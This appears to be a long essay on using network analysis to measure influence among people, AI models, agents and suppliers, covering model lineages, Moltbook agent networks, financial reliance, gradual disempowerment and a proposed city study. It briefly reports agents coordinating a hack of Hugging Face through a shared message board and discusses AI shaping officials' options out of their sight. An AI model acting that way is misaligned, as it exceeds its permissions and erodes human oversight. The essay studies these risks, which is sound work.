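All of these tests need something to observe, such as a nomination, a stated position or a decision, but some influence prevents the dispute that would have revealed it. Suppose a manufacturer dislikes ten proposals for stricter rules on smoke. The backers of seven drop them because they expect the manufacturer to object. The other three come to a vote because their backers are unusually strong, and the manufacturer loses two of them. A researcher who studies only the votes will conclude that the manufacturer wins a third of its disputes, although it avoided eight of the ten rules.

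The factory may never have spoken to the people who dropped the seven proposals. In that case the network correctly contains no tie between them, and better questions about money, advice or discussion wouldn't help. The researcher would have to ask leaders which ideas they had given up and whose objections they expected, then draw an arrow from each leader to the person or organization they took into account. These answers could also be wrong. A councillor may blame the factory for the end of a proposal that had no support anyway, and the factory may not have cared about it.

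Shared beliefs can keep issues from arising even if nobody anticipates an objection. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Stone (2009) points out that Dahl described New Haven as having a prevailing system of beliefs to which all its major groups subscribed. This fits poorly with a picture of many groups defending their separate interests. If everybody accepts that the town should keep business taxes low, for example, business leaders don't need to win that argument, and they may look like one group among many in every dispute that does occur.

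Business leaders may have used newspapers and schools to spread the belief that higher taxes would drive employers away. People may instead hold it because their jobs depend on local firms, or because it is true. A group can benefit from a shared belief without having created it, and a survey of current ties can't show where the belief came from.

Other influence runs through ties that are missing from the chosen record. A rich landowner, for example, might sit on no boards or committees and get his way through other people. A network of shared memberships would leave him out. A discussion network might include him, but probably with few ties. If he dealt with the town through a single lieutenant, his betweenness would be 0, because no shortest path between two other people can run through someone with only one tie. The lieutenant would look like the broker. A researcher might still find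 the landowner by asking about reputations, as Hunter did, which is a good reason to keep that method despite its circularity. Researchers can then look more closely at anyone who has a strong reputation but a marginal position in the network.

A kind of tie can also stop being informative. Murray and Jordan (2019) write in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance* that shared directors were a reliable guide to American corporate power for most of the twentieth century, but that the network they formed has declined in recent decades. Some scholars concluded that the corporate elite had broken up and lost its collective influence on policy. Murray and Jordan object that a stable inner circle of highly connected individuals remains and that the policy planning network, which links companies to organizations such as think tanks, has grown. If they are right, the corporate elite changed how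 its members connected, and researchers who kept counting shared directors mistook that change for a loss of power.

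## What has been mapped among people, AI systems and their suppliers

No town study of the 1970s could have recorded ties to AI systems. Researchers have begun to map which models developers build from which others, which products run on which models, which AI agents reply to each other, and how far firms rely on outside suppliers. Much of this data comes from platforms' own records, so it doesn't depend on people remembering their contacts. But a platform records only what passes through it, and most of these maps show supply or contact rather than influence.

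### Which models descend from which

Developers often adapt an existing AI model instead of training one from scratch. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), add a small trained component called an adapter, or merge it with other models. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, lets developers record which model they started from.

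*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these entries to map the descent of 1.86 million models. Each node is a model, and a directed tie runs from a parent to a model derived from it. The researchers downloaded the data through the platform's API, an interface for computer programs. The earlier maps they cite cover from 128 to 1.1 million models.

IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Only two of them, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Some lineages on the platform reach nearly 40 generations, but in many families most derivatives are made directly from one central model.

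The number of ties is less certain than the number of models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3.02 million ties in a July 2025 snapshot of about 1.86 million models. If each model had at most one parent, there would be fewer ties than models. Merged models have several parents, but Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivation. Their comparison of parents' and children's licences covers only 320,065 cases. The count of 3.02 million may include some ties more than once, which would inflate the degree of the models they connect.

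Other ties are missing from the map. If a developer doesn't record which model theirs was built from, the derivative looks like a new model. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 count as separate families because each is listed as a base model. The map also leaves out closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private.

The map shows which models were derived from others, which is different from influence or even use. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most direct derivatives, but the most downloaded model is one that detects explicit images, so the top-ranked model depends on whether a researcher counts derivatives or downloads.

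Laufer and his colleagues also compared the structured descriptions that accompany the models. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Researchers expect a similar likeness between structurally equivalent actors. Shared software may explain part of the likeness between models, because fine-tuning tools fill in some of the documentation. About 30% of the derivative models' information pages contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Models with similar descriptions also don't necessarily behave alike.

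The licences provide some evidence against strong control by the parent's maker. In about 15% of the 320,065 cases, the child had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. The maker of a popular model is therefore central in the map but can't rely on people downstream to follow its conditions. These figures don't measure how often makers tried to enforce them.

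### Which products run on which models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with limited human involvement, such as filling in a web form or updating a customer record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agent products as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a web browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The index records which models the products run on, so one can read it as a map of ties from products to models, although it isn't a network study.

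Nearly all the products depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one supplier could affect many products at once.

A product depends less on its supplier when it has alternatives, as Emerson's theory implies. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among models from different providers, but HubSpot's agent platform supports only OpenAI's models. A map of current suppliers doesn't distinguish a product that could switch tomorrow from one that would need a year. Like the Towertown records, it also doesn't show the size of each tie.

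The boundary favours prominent products. Each had to be public, suit general tasks and meet at least one test of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Smaller products may rely more on free models, and systems that companies build for internal use are missing. Staufer and his colleagues used public documents and wrote to the companies. Of these, 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), an earlier edition, covers 67 systems and also records their base models. It used broader criteria, so the drop to 30 systems in the later edition doesn't mean the market shrank.

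*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. A bank that buys a customer-service tool may never deal with a chip maker, but it can still be linked to one in four steps, through the tool's vendor, the model's developer and a cloud provider.

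Some companies now operate in several of these layers. A bank with one contract for cloud storage and another for a language model may depend on the same company for both. The report describes this structure but doesn't count the ties in it.

### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Moltbook is an online forum, organized much like Reddit, on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, downloaded every post that its public interface offered on the morning of 2 February 2026. They drew a tie from each commenting account to the account whose post or comment it answered, which gave 161,320 directed ties among 17,417 accounts. The top 10% of accounts received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and most ties ran in one direction only. These figures measure contact and don't show whether a reply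 changed what anybody did.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) maps the same platform but reports an average degree of 4.164, while Hou and Ji's figures work out at about 9.3 outgoing ties per account. It also describes local cohesion as low, whereas Hou and Ji found more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they used for comparison. The two maps may cover different dates or define ties differently. Both measure contact, as do the tests of core and periphery in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026).

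Logs avoid some of the errors that Bernard, Killworth and Sailer found, because the platform stores each comment with its time and author. But a reply network doesn't record reading, so if an agent reads a post and later repeats its claims without commenting, the network contains no tie between that agent and the post's author.

It is also unclear what a node represents. Suppose one person runs 30 of the 100 accounts in a discussion and has them comment on each other. A map of accounts shows a tightly connected group of 30, which would be a single node on a map of operators. A map of underlying models would group the accounts differently again. The studies also disagree about whether people take part. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a platform that humans and agents share, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, write that it has no human users.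 Hou and Ji add that people write the agents' instructions, so some of the patterns may reflect those people's choices.

### Testing whether the contact had any effect

Several of these studies score agents with PageRank, a measure that Google's founders developed for web pages. An agent scores higher if it receives comments from agents that themselves score highly:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{k_u}$$

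Here $N$ is the number of agents, the sum covers every agent $u$ that has commented on $v$, and $k_u$ is the number of agents that $u$ has commented on. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) uses PageRank to measure "overall influence" on Moltbook. This method infers influence from who comments on whom, so a post that draws ridicule raises its author's score as much as one that draws agreement.

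Li and colleagues calculated PageRank for each day's network of comments and found that the share held by the top agents fell sharply after the first few days. The agents at the top also kept changing. They also counted "supernodes", the agents above the largest gap in the day's ranking, and found fewer than ten each day. The turnover at the top is more informative than this count, which is weak evidence because every ranking has a largest gap, and in a very unequal ranking it is usually near the top.

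They then tested influence itself. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they took a set number of its own posts from before and after, such as 20 on each side, and measured how similar these were to the post it had commented on. If the post influenced the agent, the later ones should be more similar:

$$\Delta = \text{similarity after} - \text{similarity before}$$

The average change was about zero, about the same as for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. Votes made no visible difference either. Agents' later posts moved no closer to their own most popular posts than would be expected by chance.

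This is a much better test than a centrality score, and it suggests that most contact on Moltbook had little lasting effect on what agents wrote. It could still miss some influence. If agents comment on subjects they are already posting about that week, their later posts would normally become less similar to the ones they commented on, and a small effect of commenting might only offset that decline. The test also covers only the content and wording of later posts, so it would miss an agent that accepted a false claim about some software and acted on it elsewhere without posting about software again.

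Li and his colleagues also tried a method close to the one Hunter had used in Atlanta. They asked in posts on Moltbook who its influential users were. The agents didn't converge on any names and often gave references that the language models had made up. Hunter's informants were choosing among real people, though they disagreed about how to rank Atlanta's leaders.

Agents can also be in contact inside a company's own systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that used a shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days.

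### Experiments that place agents in a network

A prominent agent on a platform may hold its position because of its model, its instructions or its operator, whereas a researcher running an experiment can choose which agent is at the centre. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes groups whose hub, the best-connected agent, was confident but wrong. In one test with 24 agents, the group adopted the hub's answer in one setting and recovered in another, which raised its collective accuracy by 0.64.

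The discussion tests use DeGroot updating, in which each agent's new estimate is a weighted average of its own previous estimate and those of its contacts. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, with each agent's weights adding up to 1. In a connected group like the one below, the estimates converge, and the share $\pi_j$ of agent $j$'s first estimate in the final result follows from

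$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i w_{ij}$$

This has the same form as Coleman's equation for power, with weights in place of dependence. Suppose a hub has three followers with no ties to each other. The hub gives itself a weight of 0.4 and each follower 0.2. Each follower divides its weight between the hub and itself:

| Weight each follower gives the hub | Hub's share of the final estimate | Each follower's share |
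|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the hub starts with an estimate of 1 and the followers start with the correct value of 0, the group ends at 0.57 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Both cases have the same ties, so a centrality score that ignores the weights would give the hub the same value in both.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* also reports that a simplified mathematical model predicts the estimates of groups running on Qwen models. That makes the result easier to extend, but the groups are small and follow a fixed rule for updating.

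The kind of agent that holds a prominent position can also affect what spreads through a network. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents first formed a network on their own. The researchers then fixed the ties and tracked what share of agents gave correct or made-up answers in each round. Correct information was more likely to spread when the prominent types of agent were reliable on the task, and made-up content could become more common when they were not. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in groups that mix models.

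The wording of agents' instructions can affect a group's performance more than its network does. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) used language-model agents to repeat an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which people searched a grid for points and could learn from their contacts. The human groups earned more in networks with shorter paths. One type of agent also did so in total over 15 rounds, but not in the final round. Agents with the default instructions nearly always started in the middle of the grid, and the network made no difference to them. One sentence in the instructions about where to start changed the group's earnings more than three times as much as the full range of networks did.

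That experiment compares whole networks, so it can't show whether the agent at the centre had more influence than the others. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) has the same limitation. It studies how a group reaches consensus in networks that differ in betweenness, closeness and clustering.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measures influence more directly, by recording how an agent responds when different numbers of its contacts have shared a post. From these responses alone, the researchers could predict how sharing would develop in a network, provided they had tested agents with the same numbers of contacts as those in the network. The predictions closely matched full simulations with the language model.

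The prediction works partly because the experiment is simple. The agents had no memory and saw only how many contacts had shared, not which ones, so no sender could be more persuasive than another. The results come from one model, one set of instructions and four posts. The researchers expect to need more than one measured response for agents with memories or different personalities.

### How far firms rely on AI suppliers

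The best figures on reliance concern financial firms. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board surveyed its member authorities about how they monitor AI, and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one from an international organization, or so its wording suggests; the total may include the latter. Its report also summarizes surveys of firms, of which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran some of the most detailed:

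| UK financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that an outside company implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Share of the top three among the model providers that firms named | 18% | 44% |

The top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use in 2024. Outside companies had implemented 33% of all AI uses, and the firms rated about 16% of these as highly material, so only about 5% of AI uses were both external and highly material. The firms made these ratings themselves, and a bank may not discover how much it needs a tool until the tool fails.

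In 2024, over 90% of the financial firms in Switzerland that used AI were using chatbots from AI companies. The tie is therefore common among these firms, but the figure doesn't distinguish between using a chatbot to polish letters and using one to decide on loans.

Concentration is also different from dependence. Suppose two countries each have ten banks that use the same three providers. In the first country, each bank has a single provider and would need two years to replace it. In the second, each bank uses all three and can move work among them within a day. The top three providers have the whole market in both countries, but only banks in the first would be in serious trouble if their provider raised its prices or shut down.

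Authorities would need to know how easily firms can switch suppliers to tell these cases apart. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities examine this in depth. It suggests collecting estimates of the cost and time of switching, along with the number of competing providers, none of which appear in a list of a firm's current suppliers.

The board also suggests recording how far firms let AI systems decide automatically and where a person stays involved, which would bring the data closer to actual decisions. Suppose a loan officer consults a chatbot 38 times in a month about the wording of letters and twice about whether to reject an applicant. A log that counts sessions would record 40 uses without distinguishing the two that concerned a loan decision.

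A broader survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with AI agents. Companies can experiment with agents without relying on them, and Staufer and his colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

None of these studies maps the people, AI systems and suppliers of a whole town, agency or firm. Moltbook comes closest to a whole community, but it is a forum and has no budget to divide or school to build. Records for a single firm would be hard to assemble. Staufer and his colleagues point out that a platform on which businesses build agents can't foresee every use, and that a business deploying an agent can't inspect its underlying model. A researcher would therefore need the firm's records of who consults the system and about what, and information from its suppliers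 about the models and services behind the system.

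## Would position in such a network show influence?

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and his co-authors gave a reason for collecting such records. They introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over their work, without any AI system seizing control. *Position*, a version of the argument for a machine-learning conference that year, distinguishes two sources of people's current influence. People vote and choose what to buy, and institutions need their labour to function. That need gives institutions a reason to respect what people want, and the reason weakens as AI replaces workers.

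The second source is Emerson's rule that one person's power over another equals the other's dependence on them. If a city can't issue permits without its clerks, it has to take some account of them. The clerks lose this leverage if software does most of the processing, even if they keep their jobs and still talk to the same people.

This hypothesis about the future may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. Institutions can also refuse a system or remove it. Researchers should therefore measure how much influence people lose by relying on AI, ideally before they have lost much of it.

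### Measures that others have proposed

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that there is no widely accepted metric for the loss of human agency. They propose examining decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement settles a decision, and in particular minimal ones, which could no longer settle it if any member left. This approach doesn't require a map of ties.

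Suppose three officials decide on permits by majority. Any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions. If the city gives one official's vote to an AI system, the system belongs to two of the three. If the city lets the system decide alone, it is the only minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux regard a single minimal coalition that decides everything as the end state of lost agency. A mayor who decided everything would also be a single minimal coalition, so it matters who is in the coalition.

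Coalitions are easy to identify where there are voting rules, but much influence comes before the vote. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes which options people see, and they never hear of the ones it leaves out. For example, three officials might choose the site of every new school from a list that an AI system had drawn up. Every minimal coalition would consist only of humans, but a record of who supplies options to whom would at least show where the list came from.

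*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) comes closer to the town studies, because it puts people and AI agents in one directed network. A tie is a channel through which one agent's output influences what another does. The score of an AI agent $m_i$ is its out-degree divided by the highest out-degree of any AI agent $m_j$ in the network:

$$\eta(m_i) = \frac{d_{\text{out}}(m_i)}{\max_j d_{\text{out}}(m_j)}$$

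The paper uses this score in a theorem about governing such groups. The theorem also holds for any other score that is zero only for agents without outgoing ties and never falls when someone adds a tie. Betweenness fails both conditions. In the chain of five, F1 has a tie but scores 0, and closing the chain into a ring lowers D's score. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on out-degree being a good measure of influence. It may not be one, since an assistant that sends storm warnings to 200 employees would outscore one that drafts every permit decision for a single official.

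*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes mapping which AI systems feed into which decisions, where people check the output, and where one system's output becomes another's input. The researcher would then look for bottlenecks and actors that much of the network relies on. This seems a better starting point for a city, since the map includes the decisions themselves.

### What carries over from the town studies

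The best argument for applying the method to AI is that its theory of power does not require actors to be people. The nodes in the Towertown network were organizations. Coleman's model requires only that actors have interests and control, and a company that controls access to a model has something others want. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) likewise infer that "dependencies create power". They searched public documents for relationships involving 36 model developers and, after filtering, had a network of 4,520 organizations. Inside a city administration, software logs could also give a fuller record than the interviews of the 1970s did.

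Their results also show that an organization's position means little without an account of what the network represents. Google has the most ties and the highest betweenness, OpenAI has the highest PageRank, and Nvidia has the most organizations within two steps downstream. A fifth measure, SpringRank, orders organizations from upstream suppliers to downstream users, with the chip manufacturer TSMC first and US federal agencies near the bottom. Cen and colleagues note that the ties record reported relationships but not the size of deals, and that private deals are missing.

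A more serious objection is that a central AI system may do nothing like what central people did in Altneustadt. Laumann and Pappi expected influence at the centre because coordinators have to bring others to agreement. A model that answers 500 questions a day has ties to everybody but may never bring two people together.

Research on Moltbook shows the risk of borrowing only the vocabulary of earlier network studies. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found an average path of 2.39 steps between agents and took this to allow relatively efficient information flow. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) used high betweenness as a sign that an agent spans a structural hole, Burt's term for a gap between groups where a go-between gains information and control. But when Li and colleagues tested the effect of commenting on a post, the agents' later posts became no more similar to it, so short paths between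 agents may not carry much influence.

This objection largely defeats the argument from centrality, but not the argument from dependence. Dependence gives leverage to whoever can withhold something, usually the supplier rather than the software. Software can still affect decisions through its recommendations, without anyone threatening to withhold it. A researcher has to look for these two kinds of influence separately, and both depend on details that a list of ties leaves out.

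### Copies of one model

Suppose 40 officials have no ties to each other, and each uses their own copy of the same model. If each copy counts as a separate actor, it has one tie and a betweenness of 0. If all the copies count as a single actor, that actor has 40 ties and a betweenness of 780, because it lies between every pair of officials.

Neither map is right. If the copies share no memory, nothing that one official types can reach another, so the map that treats the copies as one is wrong to show a go-between for 780 pairs of officials. But the copies may all have the same tendency, such as recommending against applications with incomplete drawings, and would then push 40 officials in the same direction. The map with 40 separate copies doesn't show this.

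A practical rule is to choose nodes by looking at what changes together. All 40 copies change when the developer updates the model, but only the planning department's copies change when that department rewrites its instructions. A researcher could therefore draw one node for each deployment (all copies with the same instructions, data and permissions) and a separate node for the developer, tied to every deployment. Deployments that share a database would also be tied to each other. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) gives another reason to separate deployments: treating AI as a single entity can hide interactions between agents with different designs and roles in an organization.

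### Advice, labour and permission

A single tie that carries permission can matter more than a thousand that carry advice. An official may ask a system whether to approve a permit, have it write the letter, and need its clearance before a payment goes out. The official can ignore the advice and, given time, could replace the system's labour, but can't make the payment without its permission.

Labour is the easiest of the three to misread. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, criticizes many proposed measures for not distinguishing uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. People who have AI write all of their code are not necessarily disempowered. An engineer may come to depend on software to draw her plans and still decide where the bridge goes.

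AI can also become part of a tie between people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that communication channels once controlled by humans are increasingly AI-powered. If a tool summarizes the planning department's messages for the mayor, it affects what she reads, but the records still show only planning writing to the mayor. The researcher therefore has to add the tool to the path between the department and the mayor.

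Ties among the officials may change too. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) finds that using language models for work tasks reduces people's intentions to ask colleagues for help, but not when they use the models in a shared workspace that colleagues can see. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot across many firms, found no change in the time Copilot users actually spent in meetings, and larger changes in habits that workers could adjust on their own.

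If a junior planner starts asking the system instead of an experienced colleague, the colleague loses a tie and the system gains one. But the colleague may have more influence than before if the system answers from a manual she wrote, so the change in ties doesn't show that influence has moved from her to the system.

### Whether the user can switch

In 2026 a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic became an unintended test of how well the government could do without one AI supplier. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two of them. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

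Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on the old one would take much longer. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and one contractor's chief executive thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Claude was also built into Maven, an intelligence platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly finished. The Pentagon announced in early October, over a month late, that it had stopped using Claude. A BBC story that appears in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools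 after blacklisting company, BBC told* cited people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon had still been using Claude a week earlier.

The Department of Health and Human Services had the same supplier. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the department had given Claude to all of its staff in December and moved to disable it as soon as the order came. A survey of suppliers would have recorded the same tie for both departments, and a count of users might well have found more at the health department.

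The time each department took is still only a rough measure of dependence. The Defense Department's delay has no official explanation. Some staff were stalling because they expected the dispute to pass, and the designation was before the courts until an appeals court upheld it on 25 September, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* describes. The health department's quick shutdown doesn't show what work its staff left undone.

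The case is also evidence against inferring power from position in the supply chain. Federal agencies are near the bottom of Cen and colleagues' ranking, yet one of them expelled a supplier ranked far above it. Counts of who supplies whom don't measure a government's power to forbid its contractors to deal with a company.

A network study can also miss indirect suppliers. FedScoop reported that one federal agency listed a security tool from Andesite AI, which accessed Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service. If a researcher had asked the agency to name its suppliers, it might not have mentioned Anthropic.

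### An office, a contractor and a supplier

An invented case shows how much dependence can vary while the ties stay the same. Office O hires contractor K to run its permit software, and both use a model from AI supplier M. All three have ties to each other, so each has a degree of 2, a closeness of 1 and a betweenness of 0. Now suppose the researcher also knows how much each depends on the others:

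| Depends on: | O | K | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| K | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| M | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

O's 0.3 in the last column could come from a finding that 60% of its work runs through M's model and that it has no other way to do half of that. M hardly needs either customer. Coleman's equation, $p = pZ$, gives M three quarters of the power, and the other rows show what changes it:

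| | O | K | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| O and K halve their dependence on M and rely on themselves instead | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| M's row becomes (0.15, 0.15, 0.7) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Both changes | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The ties are the same in all of these cases. O and K could reach the second row by keeping a rival model ready or training staff to work without a model. M would move towards the third row if O and K became more important customers.

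The equation has a simple solution here. Let $d$ be how much O and K each depend on M, and $s$ how much M depends on the two of them together. Then

$$p_M = d\,(1-p_M) + (1-s)\,p_M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_M = \frac{d}{d+s}$$

The shares of power depend only on the ratio of $d$ to $s$, which is a serious weakness with AI suppliers. Suppose O and K use the model only to polish a newsletter, so that $d$ is 0.01, and M has millions of other customers, so that $s$ is 0.001. M's share of power is then 0.91, higher than when the office needed the model for permits. A researcher should report $d$ alongside the shares and be suspicious of any result in which a large company appears to have great power over people who barely use its product.

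The results also depend on where the network's boundary is drawn. M's 0.9 includes its dependence on outsiders. Suppose 0.4 of it is dependence on a chip maker, N, which depends 0.05 on M and otherwise on itself. With N in the network, M's share falls from 0.75 to 0.11 and N gets 0.86. M still has three times as much power as O and K together, so the comparison between M and its customers is less sensitive to the boundary than the shares are.

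### Whose choice the system carries out

Even a good estimate of M's power doesn't show who exercises it. In the Pentagon dispute, the limits on use came from Anthropic. According to PBS, the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. If Claude had refused such a task because of Anthropic's policy, an arrow from Claude to the analyst would have represented the company's decision as Claude's.

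*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the work among people, who set objectives and permissions; models, which produce recommendations or actions; and institutions, which determine what happens as a result. When a system recommends refusing a permit, the reason may be the city's own rule, the contractor's instructions, the developer's training, or a quirk of the training data that nobody chose.

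A researcher can separate some of these by rerunning the same old files through the system and changing one thing at a time. Suppose that, out of 200 applications, rewriting the city's instructions changes 50 recommendations, while replacing the model changes 6. The recommendations would then mostly reflect the city's choices. If the numbers were reversed, the model would matter more, although the test couldn't show whether its developer had intended the result. The town studies had little need to consider unintended influence, because they looked for people who wanted something.

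### A study of one city administration

A study of one medium-sized city could give a first answer to whether any of this predicts decisions. It would need to cover decisions that officials make often and document well, such as building permits, housing inspections and small grants. The actors would be everyone involved in those decisions: perhaps 20 teams of officials, their contractors, each deployment of the AI system, its developer, and any state authority that can overrule the city.

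Researchers would record advice, labour and permission as separate networks, along with who draws up the options. Logs and contracts can supply most of the ties. Interviews would cover what the logs can't, mainly how long each team would need to replace the system and what it would use instead. Researchers should not ask officials how much the system influences them, because the same people would be reporting the ties and may also misjudge the influence. In research by Anthropic, users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on the output.

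To test whether the system's advice changes officials' minds, researchers could ask them to write down a provisional decision in a random half of the cases before seeing its recommendation. The researchers could then count how often the final decision moves towards the recommendation. RAND suggests tracking how often people override an AI system, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is.

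A low rate of overrides is ambiguous, because officials who accept 98% of recommendations may agree with them. The forum post suggests testing this by sending the people overseeing a system some cases that they ought to flag. Officials who catch 45 of 50 planted errors are reading the files, while those who catch only 5 are rubber-stamping them. The researchers would use dummy files so that no real applicant suffers. A reply to the post points out that this test won't reveal officials who notice an error but keep quiet because they fear liability.

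The main test is a trial withdrawal. Each team would work for one month without the system and another with a rival model, in random order, with a backup for anything urgent. If decisions change with the rival model, the original's advice probably mattered. If they change only when there is no system, the teams may have relied on its labour, or both models may give the same advice. A backlog alone would show that the teams depend on the system, but not that it affects their decisions. The month without a system would also show whether the city can still work without it, a check Moon and Boudreaux recommend to organizations.

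To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 70% to 60%, the trial needs about 360 cases with the system and 360 without. It will need more than that because cases from the same team surely resemble each other.

Before the withdrawal begins, the researchers would use the dependence networks to rank the 20 teams by how much they expect each team's decisions to change, and publish the ranking. The method fails if the decisions of the top-ranked teams change no more than those of the bottom-ranked teams. It also fails, though less severely, if the number of times each team uses the system predicts the changes just as well, because mapping dependence would then be unnecessary.

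With only 20 teams, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation. A study of one city could therefore refute the claim that position is a strong guide to influence, but could easily miss a weak relation. A month may also be too short, because officials who have followed a system's standards for two years may go on applying them after it is gone. Their decisions would then look the same even though the standards came from the system. Comparing those decisions with files from before the city bought the system would help detect this, if the law and the applicants haven't changed too much since.
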